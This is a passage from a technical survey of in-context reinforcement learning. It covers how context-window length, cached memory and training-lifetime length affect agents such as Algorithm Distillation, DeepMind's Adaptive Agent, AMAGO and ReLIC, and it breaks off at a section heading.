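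Later work on the same small tasks has mostly used similar windows. Ma and colleagues used windows of four episodes in Dark Room and two in Dark Key-to-Door for standard Algorithm Distillation. The best length seems to vary between harder control tasks, as Beaussant and Mounsif found with much longer windows.

### A long window filled with expert play

A long window alone is not enough for in-context reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues trained a second set of transformers with the same architecture and the same multi-episode windows, but only on recordings of experts, a method they call expert distillation. The returns of these agents stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. They rose slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to the random starting cells, because an agent that starts beside the key may find it by accident.

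They attribute the failure to the lack of exploration in expert recordings, since an agent on an unfamiliar task has to explore. The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* adds that every expert episode ends in success, so the transformer can't learn how to respond when the reward doesn't come. The post speculates that such an agent keeps returning to some goal position familiar from training. Under either explanation, the window may contain a record of the agent's failures, but outer training hasn't taught the agent to use it.

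Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested whether the recordings must come from a real learning algorithm in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They replaced the recordings with imitations, made by taking a policy that already had the goal's location and having it act at random with probability ε. They lowered ε from 1 to 0, a little after every action, and kept the last tenth of each history free of noise. The result looks like a learning history, although no learning took place. Transformers trained on these histories did as well in Dark Room and Key-to-Door as transformers trained on real ones, while expert recordings failed again.

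### How improvement outlasts the window

Laskin and colleagues publish maps of the trained transformer's attention, in which the window fills up after 200 timesteps, or four episodes of 50. A test lifetime in the grid rooms has 1,000 episodes, so by the end the window covers 0.4% of it. The agent keeps improving after the window is full. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) reports that the earlier in-context method needed hundreds of episodes in grid worlds. Yet an agent that can see only its last four episodes would seem unable to build on the hundreds before them.

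Part of the explanation is that each visit to the goal records its location in the window again, so the location can stay there for a whole lifetime even though no single record lasts longer than four episodes. The attention maps are consistent with this, since after 1,900 timesteps, in the 38th episode, the transformer still attended to several earlier episodes in the window when choosing its next action.

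Renewal preserves knowledge but does not explain gradual improvement, which requires the agent's recent behaviour to indicate how far it has progressed. Training stretches begin at random places in the histories, so an empty window is not evidence of an early stage of learning. The transformer has to infer the stage from what later fills the window. Windows of aimless steps and zero rewards mostly come from early in the histories, when the source algorithm was still exploring, while windows with direct routes to the goal come from late in them. An ideal imitator with a truncated history would make the same inference about the source algorithm's progress, alongside the inference about the task that Ma and colleagues call posterior sampling.

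When the source algorithm chose the action that follows a window, it had, on the whole, learned a little more than the window reflects. The best prediction is therefore slightly better behaviour than the window contains. When the agent acts on this prediction, the better behaviour enters the window, and the next prediction builds on it.

A toy calculation shows that improvement can continue for much longer than the window. Suppose the source algorithm's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 1,000 episodes, or 0.1 percentage points per episode. The average over the last four episodes lags behind the current rate by 2.5 episodes, or 0.25 points. A transformer that has learned to perform 0.25 points above the average of its window will also improve by 0.1 points per episode and reach 100% after 1,000 episodes, with no more than four episodes in its window at any time. The window only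 has to supply the current level of performance, because the weights contain the rule for improving on it.

The calculation leaves out noise. The success rate over four episodes is a very rough measure of skill. If the true rate is 50%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 25 percentage points, a hundred times the improvement that the transformer would have to add. Individual actions contain more information than outcomes, but the performance of an agent of this kind should still drift up and down somewhat.

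#### Prompts from partly trained policies

One experiment by Laskin and colleagues bears directly on this explanation. Before letting the agent act on unfamiliar Dark Room tasks, they filled its window with the behaviour of policies from different points in the source algorithm's training on those tasks, from nearly random to nearly expert. If the window conveys a stage of learning, the agent should continue improving from the stage shown in the prompt. If only the goal's location matters, a single reward in the prompt should be enough for the agent to act near-optimally at once, even if a poor policy earned it.

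The agent improved on every prompt until it was close to optimal, and it got there faster when the prompt came from a better policy. The transformer trained on expert recordings improved slightly and then stayed at the level of the policy that produced its prompt.

This result is consistent with the agent continuing from the stage of learning shown in its context. A simpler explanation is also possible, because better policies reach the goal more often. A prompt from a nearly random policy may contain no reward, so the agent would have to find the goal first, and that alone would make it slower. Comparing prompts that have the same rewards but differ in how skilful the movement between them is would separate the two explanations.

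The LessWrong post favours a simple rule in which the agent returns to where a success happened if its window contains one, and otherwise moves more or less at random. In Dark Room, one recent success in the window is enough for this rule to work. The post allows for one correction, which is that the agent acts less competently the more its window looks like an incompetent learner's. This is equivalent to the stage-of-learning explanation. The post disagrees with Laskin and colleagues mainly about whether such behaviour counts as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

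#### Evidence from histories without learning

Zisman and colleagues' synthetic histories are a stronger test because only the amount of random movement changes as they progress, so there is no learning rule for the transformer to recover. The transformer's context window held four episodes in Dark Room, four in Key-to-Door and five in Watermaze, while the test lifetimes lasted 250, 1,000 and 200 episodes respectively. Evidently, the goal's location and a signal of how skilled recent behavior was were enough for learning in these tasks.

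The researchers also varied how quickly the noise fades. In Key-to-Door, results were best when ε fell by about seven millionths per action, and worse when it fell faster or slower. The researchers suggest that a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data, and that a slow one may hide the improvement from a transformer with a short window.

The slow rate of improvement complicates the second suggestion. Even at the best pace, seven millionths per action, the gain over a window of 160 timesteps is only about 0.1 percentage points. From a single window, the transformer can estimate how noisy the behaviour is, but it cannot detect such a small improvement. Something besides copying a visible trend must therefore have helped these agents improve.

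Zisman and colleagues also built a set of histories in which the noise never disappeared, so that even the best policy in the Dark Room data scored only 6.36 per episode. The agent trained on these histories scored 14.08, which suggests that it did more than move on to the last stage in its data. In Key-to-Door, the best policy in the data scored 1.0 and the trained agent scored 1.74. The corresponding scores in Watermaze were 0.52 and 0.92.

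One possible reason is that imitation can remove noise. When the Dark Room policy chooses among its five actions at random half the time, it still takes its preferred action 60% of the time and each of the others only 10%. A transformer that favours the most probable action will recover the preferred action and drop most of the random ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested something similar to explain why Algorithm Distillation's own agent imitates poor play so badly. If this is right, the agent needs to know where the goal is and how a purposeful policy would reach it, and four episodes are plenty for that.

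### Failed searches and other losses

Once information leaves the window, the agent loses it unless it can renew it. The clearest example is the record of places it has searched without success. A four-episode window is barely long enough to hold one efficient search of the ordinary Dark Room. The harder version has 288 cells besides the centre, so a search would take at least 15 episodes of 20 timesteps.

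To estimate how much forgetting slows the search, suppose the harder room is divided into 15 parts and the agent searches one per episode. With a complete record, it never searches the same part twice and finds the goal in 8 episodes on average. The average rises to about 12 if it remembers only the last four episodes, and to 15 if it remembers none. Forgetting lengthens the search but doesn't prevent success, and Laskin and colleagues' agent did learn in the harder room. A few extra episodes of searching would be hard to notice over a lifetime of 1,000 episodes.

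Rare successes are easier to lose when the window is short. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent may learn to collect the key reliably while still finding the door only by luck. If it does not find the door again within the next four episodes, it loses the door's location and has to rediscover it.

Short context windows do the most harm on tasks that involve chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that an agent cannot estimate the rules of a random environment, such as the two slot machines with similar payout rates, if its observations keep dropping out of its context window.

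### Packing more learning into a window

Shortening the learning histories is an alternative to lengthening the window. Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single copy of the agent on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes. In the shortened histories, four neighbouring episodes span about 30 episodes of the source algorithm's learning instead of three.

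In the toy calculation, shortening the histories tenfold cuts the climb from 1,000 episodes to 100. It also increases the step from the window's average to the next action from 0.25 points to 2.5, which makes the step easier to distinguish from the noise. The transformer trained on the shortened histories did learn much faster than A3C.

The main experiments used histories with a similar compression. With 100 copies acting in parallel, the network learns from all of them, but each saved history follows only one. Between one saved episode and the next, the source algorithm has also learned from 99 others. Laskin and colleagues give this as the reason their agent needed less experience than its source. If the context-size experiment used the same histories, a four-episode window covered the learning from about 400 episodes. A transformer trained on the slower history of a source algorithm that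 ran only one copy might need a longer window to get the same benefit.

Beaussant and Mounsif skipped episodes, keeping between one in four and one in ten, depending on the task. They warn that in-context learning becomes unstable when the gaps are too large, while small gaps require more computation and may slow learning at test time.

The source algorithm also causes much of Algorithm Distillation's slowness. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that gradient-based algorithms change their policies gradually, often on purpose. After such an algorithm discovers something useful, it keeps taking poor actions for several updates, and the transformer trained to imitate it learns to do the same. To address this, they train the transformer to also predict the next observation and reward, so that it can simulate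 sequences of actions and take the first step of the best one. Agents with this addition needed far fewer timesteps than agents that only imitated the source algorithm.

Dai and colleagues trained without learning histories. They joined episodes from various policies into one sequence and labelled each episode by whether it was better than all the earlier ones. At test time they always set the label to "better". Their agent solved new grid-world tasks in tens of episodes. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison of window lengths, but together they suggest that much of the slowness of improvement in Algorithm Distillation is copied from the source algorithm, rather than caused by earlier episodes falling outside the window.

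### Tasks chosen for their short episodes

At the end of training, the source algorithm scored slightly higher than the transformer that imitated it. The context window might explain this gap, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. The transformer also has to handle every task with a single set of weights, while the source algorithm trains a new set for each task. Deeper and wider transformers did better in Dark Key-to-Door, so capacity played some part.

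The number of training tasks mattered even more. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 Dark Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on unfamiliar ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks did best.

Laskin and colleagues acknowledge choosing environments that suit the method. One of their three criteria was that episodes be short enough for an ordinary transformer to hold several. They ruled out Atari partly because its episodes can last thousands of timesteps, and they name long episodes as the main limitation of their approach. If episodes lasted 1,000 timesteps, a four-episode window would hold 12,000 tokens at three tokens per timestep, compared with 600 in Dark Key-to-Door, and attention would compute 400 times as many scores.

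These tasks also have very little hidden information, less than 13 bits even for a key and a door. Watermaze has images and a continuous range of goals, but a single visit to the platform still reveals everything that distinguishes one task from another. The finding that two to four episodes are enough therefore applies to tasks where one success gives the agent nearly all the information it needs. The experiments show that improvement can continue for hundreds of episodes after the window has filled, but they don't estimate how long a window must be when the agent has to accumulate evidence over many attempts.

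Results on less convenient tasks have been mixed. Beaussant and Mounsif got Algorithm Distillation to work on simulated robots with episodes of up to 200 timesteps. But Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a version trained on the histories of a safety-constrained algorithm rarely reached the goal in a simulated driving task.

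## Ablations of memory and training length in the Adaptive Agent

In the context-size experiment with Algorithm Distillation, each longer window came with a longer training horizon, and the agent could learn nearly everything about the task from a single success. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned in richer tasks, and its developers varied memory and training length separately. They found that longer lifetimes in outer training prolonged improvement the most, and that extending the memory over more episodes helped only when training was also longer.

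### Tasks with hidden rules

The agent acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it observes through a first-person camera image. Each task in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent receives a reward for every moment the goal is satisfied. Most tasks also have production rules. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, the rule replaces those objects with others. A task can hide its rules fully or partly, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

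In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and a second destroys objects that the first rule needs. The agent therefore needs to remember which combination ruined an earlier attempt. The training tasks are similar, with chains of rules, dead ends and up to ten distractor objects.

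An episode lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second and the agent observes every fourth frame, so an episode has 75 to 300 timesteps. Every episode of a task starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces. Lifetimes in outer training have one to six episodes, so the training horizon is at most 1,800 timesteps.

As in RL², outer training maximises the reward from the whole lifetime, and it uses no learning histories. The tasks come from a pool of up to 25 billion, most of them too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so a curriculum selects among them. The simpler of two curricula compares the agent with a policy that does nothing, and keeps tasks on which the two perform differently and the agent does not yet succeed reliably. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which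 the agent's predictions of future reward are least accurate in the last episode of a lifetime. Most of the agents also spend their first four billion training steps partly imitating a previously trained teacher agent.

The main single-agent version of the Adaptive Agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. It did better with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks. Scores rose most in the second episode and kept rising up to 13 episodes, more than twice the maximum used in training. On 30 hand-written tasks, the agent improved about as quickly as human players who had practised the controls.

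### How 300 cached activations reach back 1,800 timesteps

The agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, an architecture that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) designed for long texts. A plain transformer that processes a text in segments starts each segment with no information from the one before. Transformer-XL saves the activations it computed for earlier segments, and each layer attends to these as well as to the current segment. It also encodes the distance between two positions rather than each one's place in its segment, because saved and new positions would otherwise have the same labels.

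The Adaptive Agent caches the inputs to each attention layer for the last 300 timesteps. When it chooses an action, the top layer can attend to cached activations up to 300 timesteps back. The layer below produced those activations, and it could draw on activations another 300 timesteps back when it did so. With M cached timesteps and L layers, information can therefore travel across as many as

M × L = 300 × 6 = 1,800 timesteps.

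This is the agent's effective memory length. It equals the combined length of six of the longest episodes, so it covers any lifetime in training. The team kept it constant in experiments on network size by always using six layers and varying only their width.

Direct attention covers much less, since the 300 cached timesteps hold one of the longest episodes or four of the shortest. If the agent destroys a vital object in the first of several 300-step episodes and needs to recall this in the fourth, the event is more than 600 timesteps in the past. Its effect can then reach the current action only through activations at two or more timesteps in between.

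### Losses along the relay

Information passed on in this way shares the intermediate timesteps' activations with everything else they contain. Each layer adds the output of its attention to a copy of its input (a residual connection), so an activation tends to reflect mainly its own timestep. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that residual connections make distant influence decay exponentially, and that averaging over many tokens dilutes it further. By this argument, the practical reach is on the order of one window, however many layers there are. In *Stacking SWA Notes*, lxyuan0420 works through a case where attention contributes 5% of each layer's output, so influence falls to 5% after one window, 0.25% after two and about 0.01% after three. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), however, cites measurements in which the practical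 reach does grow with depth, but much more slowly than the number of layers.

A network may still learn to preserve a particular item. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested this with five language models that processed a text one token at a time and kept only the latest 512 cached positions. The text contained a secret code, which the models had to pick from four candidates after it had left the cache. When the code had only just left, two small Qwen models picked correctly in 32% and 47% of trials, Llama 8B in 82%, Mistral 7B in 97% and Muse Glimmer in all of them. In a harder version, at least 512 tokens of filler also separated the code from an earlier sentence explaining how to recognise it. Muse Glimmer then averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, while the others stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The published designs of Muse Glimmer and Mistral both use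 sliding windows, which suggests that training with a window teaches a network to relay information, but DeLise and Cromelin point out that the models differ in many other ways.

The Adaptive Agent did train with its cache, but the way training computes weight changes may have made relaying hard to learn. In Dai, Yang and colleagues' design, gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, stop at the cached activations. The network learns to read the cache, but an error at a later timestep does not directly change how the network encoded the cached timesteps. The Adaptive Agent learned from stretches of 80 timesteps. If its gradients also stopped at the cache, outer training could directly teach it to store information for use up to 80 timesteps later, about a quarter of a long episode, and any relay across several episodes would have had to arise as a by-product.

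Results with text support this explanation. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) compares Transformer-XL with a sliding-window model that has the same theoretical reach but lets gradients cross several blocks of text. The sliding-window model used more context in practice and made better predictions. Caching still helps considerably. When Dai, Yang and colleagues compared models of equal size, extra context noticeably improved predictions up to a distance of 700 words for Transformer-XL, 300 without the cached segments and 128 for a plain transformer.

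### More memory for lifetimes that already fitted

DeepMind's team trained agents with caches of 100 to 700 timesteps to measure the effect of memory length. Each agent had 76 million parameters and trained for 25 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 200 million.

| Cached timesteps | Effective memory length | 300-step episodes attended to directly | 300-step episodes in effective memory |
|---|---|---|---|
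| 100 | 600 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 300 | 1,800 | 1 | 6 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 700 | 4,200 | 2.3 | 14 |

The agent's scores rose with memory length, following a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The gain was larger when the agent had more episodes to learn from, and larger on the tasks where it did worst.

Scores on five-episode lifetimes continued to rise as effective memory increased from 1,800 to 4,200 timesteps, even though these lifetimes last at most 1,500 timesteps and should fit within the smaller memory. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* concludes that a Transformer-XL can use activations it attends to directly more easily than older information implicit in them.

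The table is consistent with this, because even the largest cache directly covers less than half of a 1,500-step lifetime. The shortest tasks reach the limit sooner. Five of their episodes take 375 timesteps, which is slightly too many for a cache of 300 but fits in one of 500. Many of these lifetimes were therefore too long for direct attention to cover in full.

A larger cache also requires more computation per action, which may itself have improved performance. Choosing an action took about 1 billion arithmetic operations with the smallest cache and 5.8 billion with the largest. The team therefore repeated the comparison at equal total computation, which allowed the agent with the smallest cache 31 billion training steps and the agent with the largest only 8 billion. Longer memory still helped, so it was evidently a better use of computation than additional training steps, although this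 comparison cannot separate the benefit of storing more from the benefit of processing more at each step.

### Six or 24 episodes in training

The team next lengthened the memory, with almost no extra computation, by caching only every fourth timestep. The same 300 cached activations then span 1,200 timesteps directly, and six layers extend this to 7,200. With 300-timestep episodes, direct attention covers four episodes instead of one, and effective memory covers 24 instead of six.

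Skipping three out of every four timesteps could lose a brief event, such as two objects vanishing. To prevent this, a small recurrent network called a GRU first processes every timestep in order, and each output includes a summary of what has just happened. The transformer caches every fourth output. The GRU has to carry information across only three skipped timesteps, less than half a second of play, and successive camera images are usually very similar. Adding the GRU without skipping timesteps had little effect on scores.

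The team trained agents with each memory length on a maximum of either six or 24 episodes, then tested them on lifetimes of over 30 minutes. Forty-eight of the longest episodes take 32 minutes, or 14,400 timesteps. The agents again had 76 million parameters, and this time trained for 50 billion steps.

| Longest lifetime in training | Effective memory of 1,800 timesteps | Effective memory of 7,200 timesteps |
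|---|---|---|
| 6 episodes | Improvement stops after about 13 episodes | No better |
| 24 episodes | Much better in later episodes | Best |

The training horizon was the first of these limits to take effect. An agent trained on at most six episodes per lifetime cannot have learned how to use a twentieth, and a larger memory does not change that. The team suggests that longer lifetimes teach better strategies for exploring and for refining a solution. The agents trained on up to 24 episodes per lifetime got no extra training steps, so they learned these strategies from fewer lifetimes.

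Longer training helped even without more memory, which is surprising because 24 long episodes take 7,200 timesteps, four times the agent's effective memory. The agent may have repeated successful solutions, with each repeat leaving a fresh example in memory, as in Algorithm Distillation.

Renewal cannot explain the further gain from the longer memory, and the team infers that the agent combines knowledge from many episodes instead of just improving on the previous one. This goes further than Algorithm Distillation's results, where the last few episodes seemed to be enough. But subsampling also extended direct attention from one long episode to four, so the gain might come mostly from the last four episodes rather than all 24.

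#### A conflict between the two memory experiments

For agents trained on up to six episodes, raising the effective memory from 1,800 to 4,200 timesteps helped in the first experiment, but raising it to 7,200 had no effect in the second. If the benefit in the first experiment came only from attending directly to older timesteps, the second agent should have improved too, because it could attend directly to the last 1,200 timesteps instead of the last 300.

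The first experiment added activations to the cache, whereas the second only spaced the same number further apart. In discussing the second experiment, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* says that a longer cache adds capacity, which benefits the agent even when its whole lifetime already fits. If so, part of the gain in the first experiment came from having more activations to compute with. Alternatively, the coarser record may have hurt the agent about as much as the longer reach helped it, or the difference may have disappeared with 50 billion training steps instead of 25 billion. An experiment that varied the cache's size and spacing independently could distinguish these explanations.

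#### Unfamiliar clock readings

Something besides memory may explain why performance levels off after 13 episodes. At every timestep, the agent's inputs include the time left until the last episode begins. Training lifetimes have at most six 40-second episodes, so this input never exceeds 200 seconds in training. At the start of a 48-episode lifetime it would be 1,880 seconds, and a network can respond badly to values so far outside its training range. Training on up to 24 episodes would reduce this problem whether or not it taught the agent a better strategy.

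The main agent's first-episode scores were almost identical whether the lifetime had one episode or eight, which suggests that the effect is small and that the agent made little use of the information about how much time remained. However, eight episodes is much closer to the training range than 48.

### Three kinds of memory under one training recipe

The team also compared Transformer-XL with a plain GRU, whose only memory is its recurrent state, and with a GRU that could also attend to 64 of its past activations, saved every eighth timestep. All three agents had 76 million parameters and trained for 50 billion steps without a teacher.

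Transformer-XL performed best, and the GRU with attention recovered most of its performance. The plain GRU was far behind, and the team concludes that recurrent networks alone cannot adapt in these tasks. The GRU with attention used only 64 saved activations, spanning 512 timesteps. This was more than the 300 timesteps Transformer-XL could attend to directly, but far fewer than Transformer-XL's effective memory of 1,800. The GRU with attention still came close to Transformer-XL, which is further evidence that direct attention to the past is important.

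The conclusion about plain recurrent networks is less secure. The team reports tuning its settings very little, and it had chosen Transformer-XL as its standard memory. If the GRU was also trained on 80-timestep stretches, it had little chance to learn to retain information for an entire episode, and unlike the other two architectures, it could not look up earlier information.

In comparisons of this kind, the benefit of knowing the time can also be mistaken for the benefit of memory. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) studied a task from XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source grid world modelled partly on XLand (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, *XLand-MiniGrid*, 2023). A recurrent network succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a network without memory. The gap shrank to 3.3 points when the memoryless network received the current timestep as an input and was as large as the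 recurrent one. The Adaptive Agent's inputs already include the time left in the episode, so knowledge of the time probably does not explain the differences between its three memories.

### A fine-tuned agent as the yardstick

Raw rewards differ widely between XLand tasks, because some goals can be satisfied early and held for a long time while others take most of an episode to reach. To put them on one scale, the team continued to train the Adaptive Agent's weights on the 1,000 test tasks themselves, which is called fine-tuning. The score on a task is

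score = reward in the last episode / best last-episode reward of the fine-tuned agent,

where the fine-tuned agent may have any number of episodes up to 13. A score of 1 therefore means that an agent with fixed weights did as well in its last episode as one whose weights had adapted to the test tasks. Scores slightly above 1 are possible. In most of the ablations, the team reports the 20th percentile, the score that the agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of the tasks.

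Each score on this scale compares learning in context with learning by changing weights. In Wrong Pair Disappears, eight episodes brought the agent close to the fine-tuned level, so for a task like this, a few minutes of experience in memory can replace nearly all of what further training would add. However, the fine-tuned agent failed at a task that requires pushing two fragile objects together with a third, so a score of 1 there would mean very little. A low score also does not show whether the agent forgot something, explored badly or lacked a skill that only training could supply.

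The score counts only the last episode, so it does not penalise a long search. An agent that finds the solution in its second episode can get the same score after eight episodes as one that finds it in its seventh.

#### Learning from a demonstration

In another test, a fine-tuned agent played the first episode as a demonstration, which was recorded in the ordinary agent's memory. The ordinary agent then played the remaining episodes. On the median hand-written task, it did worse than the demonstration but better than an agent that had not seen a demonstration. It could copy short routes and solutions that used one or two rules. When a solution used three or more rules, it tended to retain only some of them and went back to exploring.

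Demonstrations of long, winding routes did not help. The team thinks they were probably too long for the agent's memory, although no episode exceeds 300 timesteps and the effective memory is 1,800. The explanation makes sense if the relevant limit is how far back the agent can attend directly. At timestep 100 of the second episode, a cache of 300 timesteps reaches back to timestep 100 of a 300-step demonstration. An agent that keeps pace with the demonstrator can only just attend to the part it needs, and if it falls behind, that part has already left the cache.

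### Single runs in one family of tasks

Each ablation compares one training run per setting. To justify this, the team trained five copies of the 76-million-parameter agent from different random starting weights. The largest standard deviation was 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times larger, or about 0.03 at the 20th percentile. Large effects, such as the benefit of training on more episodes, are unlikely to be due to chance. But a gain of up to about 0.06 from more memory without longer training could easily have gone unnoticed, so the "no better" result is compatible with a small improvement.

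Reveron-Fonseca found that it took about ten pairs of runs to detect a 10-point gap in final success on the XLand-MiniGrid task. Averages over 1,000 tasks should be steadier than results on one, but this finding is still a reason to be cautious about small differences.

The settings also differed between experiments, and the team warns against comparing scores across them. The memory experiments used a smaller network, the simpler curriculum and 200 million training tasks, compared with 25 billion for the main agent. A separate comparison found that the larger pool of tasks raised test scores, especially for larger networks. The range of training tasks is one of the four limits that can produce similar learning curves, and it may have limited these agents in ways that a longer memory could not fix. The team did not test the main agent with training lifetimes of 24 episodes.

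All of this evidence comes from XLand, where episodes are short and most tasks involve finding and combining objects. Transformer-XL has failed in simulated house navigation, so its success here may not carry over to other long tasks. There may be no public replication at this scale. Training the main agent took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, including a week for its teacher. *XLand-100B* (2024) notes that much of the research uses either very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones because training on many different tasks takes so much computation. Nikulin and colleagues built XLand-MiniGrid to reduce that computation. It has millions of tasks that run quickly on ordinary graphics processors, but its grid worlds replace XLand's camera images and physics with simple symbols.

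## Scaling tests with windows of thousands of timesteps

The Adaptive Agent attended directly to only a short stretch of its history and relied on relayed information for the rest. A more direct approach is to enlarge the attention window until it covers the agent's whole lifetime. One agent trained this way, with a window of 64,000 timesteps, kept improving for 175 episodes. In other tasks, much longer windows made little difference, apparently because something other than memory limited the agents.

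### AMAGO and training on whole rollouts

*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) describes context length as an agent's most important bottleneck because it limits both memory and adaptation. AMAGO is designed to train transformers on entire rollouts, which are continuous stretches of experience that can span several episodes. It learns off-policy, so it can store old rollouts and train on them many times. On-policy methods, which the first RL² agents used, need fresh experience for each round of updates.

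Off-policy training usually involves an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. If each has its own memory network, a single training step takes several passes through a long sequence. AMAGO has one transformer, which turns the history up to timestep t into a vector s_t. A small actor π and a small critic Q both read this vector, and training minimises the average over all timesteps of

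λ₀ [Q(s_t, a_t) − (r_{t+1} + γ Q̄(s_{t+1}, π̄(s_{t+1})))]² − λ₁ Q(s_t, π(s_t)).

The first term moves the critic's predictions towards a target computed with Q̄ and π̄, which are slowly changing copies of the critic and actor. The second trains the actor to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, and λ₀ and λ₁ weight the two terms. One pass over the rollout gives the loss at every timestep.

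Earlier attempts to share one network in this way were unstable. Grigsby and colleagues found that the second term was also changing the critic, which can lower that term just by predicting higher returns. AMAGO therefore prevents the second term from changing the critic. On long sequences, attention also concentrated on a few timesteps with ever larger scores until training collapsed. Extra normalisation and a different activation function prevented this.

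A long window is of little use to an agent that heavily discounts distant rewards. Few earlier methods could raise the discount factor γ above 0.99 without becoming unstable. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 timesteps away counts for 0.004% of its full value, so the agent has almost no reason to explore to find it. At γ = 0.999, the same reward counts for 37%. AMAGO trains with several values of γ at once and normally chooses actions using a value of at least 0.999.

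In AMAGO's longest test, the agent saw a cue at the first timestep and had to recall it at the last. It solved versions of up to 10,000 timesteps, when the GPU ran out of memory. Direct attention can evidently retrieve a single fact from that far back, but this task doesn't require learning from repeated attempts.

Many standard tasks don't seem to need such long windows. On a version of Dark Key-to-Door, AMAGO adapted within 500 timesteps, while Algorithm Distillation took several thousand more because its pace depends on its training data. When Grigsby and colleagues varied the window on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, success on training tasks hardly changed, and success on unfamiliar tasks fell slightly as the window grew. Frequent rewards in Meta-World reveal the goal quickly, and a longer history may only have made overfitting easier.

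The team's next paper, *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024), addresses a different bottleneck. It argues that an agent must train on very many tasks before it can adapt to new ones, and that training breaks down long before that number. Tasks with large rewards dominate the loss, so the network neglects the rest. Replacing both loss terms with classification losses, whose size doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, led to large gains on mixtures of robot tasks, video games and memory tests.

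### ReLIC's search for small objects in unseen houses

*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that does reward a long memory. A simulated robot has to find a named type of object, such as a bowl or a strawberry, in a house it has never seen. It sees through a head camera and senses how far it has moved. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn, tilt the camera or stop. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within two metres of the object with it in view, and fails if the robot hasn't done so after 500 timesteps.

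Each new episode starts the robot at a random position and gives it a random target, but the house and its objects stay the same throughout a lifetime. The objects are in random places, so the robot cannot assume that fruit will be in the kitchen. A house contains 22 objects on average, and the robot passes many of them while looking for something else. Dark Room has only one goal, so each success gives the agent a fresh record of where it is. In the house, finding the bowl again doesn't show the robot where the strawberry is, so an old sighting may be its only record of the strawberry's location.

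#### Updating the policy during a rollout

ReLIC uses full attention and trains on-policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that collects a rollout and then updates the policy. The agent must train on long rollouts to learn to use a long history, but updating only at the end of each rollout would allow very few updates. ReLIC therefore divides a rollout of T timesteps into K equal parts and updates the policy after each part. After part N, the transformer processes all N × T/K timesteps collected so far, but the loss covers only its outputs for the latest part. In the last update, the loss covers the whole rollout.

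With T = 4,096 and K = 16, ReLIC updates the policy every 256 timesteps, using a history that grows from 256 to 4,096 timesteps, so the agent trains on both short and long histories. After each update, ReLIC shuffles the earlier episodes in the history, since their order should not affect how informative they are.

#### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights always sum to one, an ordinary attention head has to draw on some past timestep even when none is relevant. Thousands of nearly identical camera images make this a serious source of noise. ReLIC gives each layer an additional learned key k_s and value v_s, called a sink. The weight on timestep i becomes

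exp(q·k_i/√d) / [exp(q·k_s/√d) + Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)].

In the main version, the sink's value vector v_s is zero, so a head that puts all its attention weight on the sink outputs zero. Some heads in the trained agent did this, while others attended to several earlier sightings of the current target.

#### From 23% to 43% in 15 episodes

After 500 million training timesteps, ReLIC found the target 23% of the time in its first episode and 43% of the time after 15 episodes of experience. Its routes also became more direct. A score that weights success by path efficiency rose from 0.07 to 0.188.

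Elawady and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical version that could not attend to earlier episodes. Its success rate stayed constant, so the first agent's improvement came from attending to them. This comparison shows that having earlier episodes in the window helps, but it doesn't measure how many the agent needs.

RL² and a Transformer-XL agent similar to the Adaptive Agent both succeeded in about 10% of episodes. Neither improved with more experience, and RL² got worse. The Transformer-XL had four layers and a cache of 256 timesteps, so its effective memory was 1,024 timesteps, or about two of the longest episodes. Training became unstable with a larger cache. But both agents were already well behind in the first episode, when they had no earlier episodes to remember, so their failure to improve may be due as much to poor training as to limited memory.

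ReLIC's two additions, partial updates and sinks, both mattered in tests with smaller houses. Without partial updates, first-episode success was 40% lower, and success rose by only 5% over the lifetime, compared with 25% for the full method. The agent reached 90% success after 200 million timesteps with sinks, but without them it was below 40% at that point and had reached only 64% after 300 million. In simpler environments, partial updates mattered only in a Dark Room with 100-timestep episodes, and sinks mattered only in a visual task with 50-timestep episodes.

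#### Learning to use the window takes longer than learning the task

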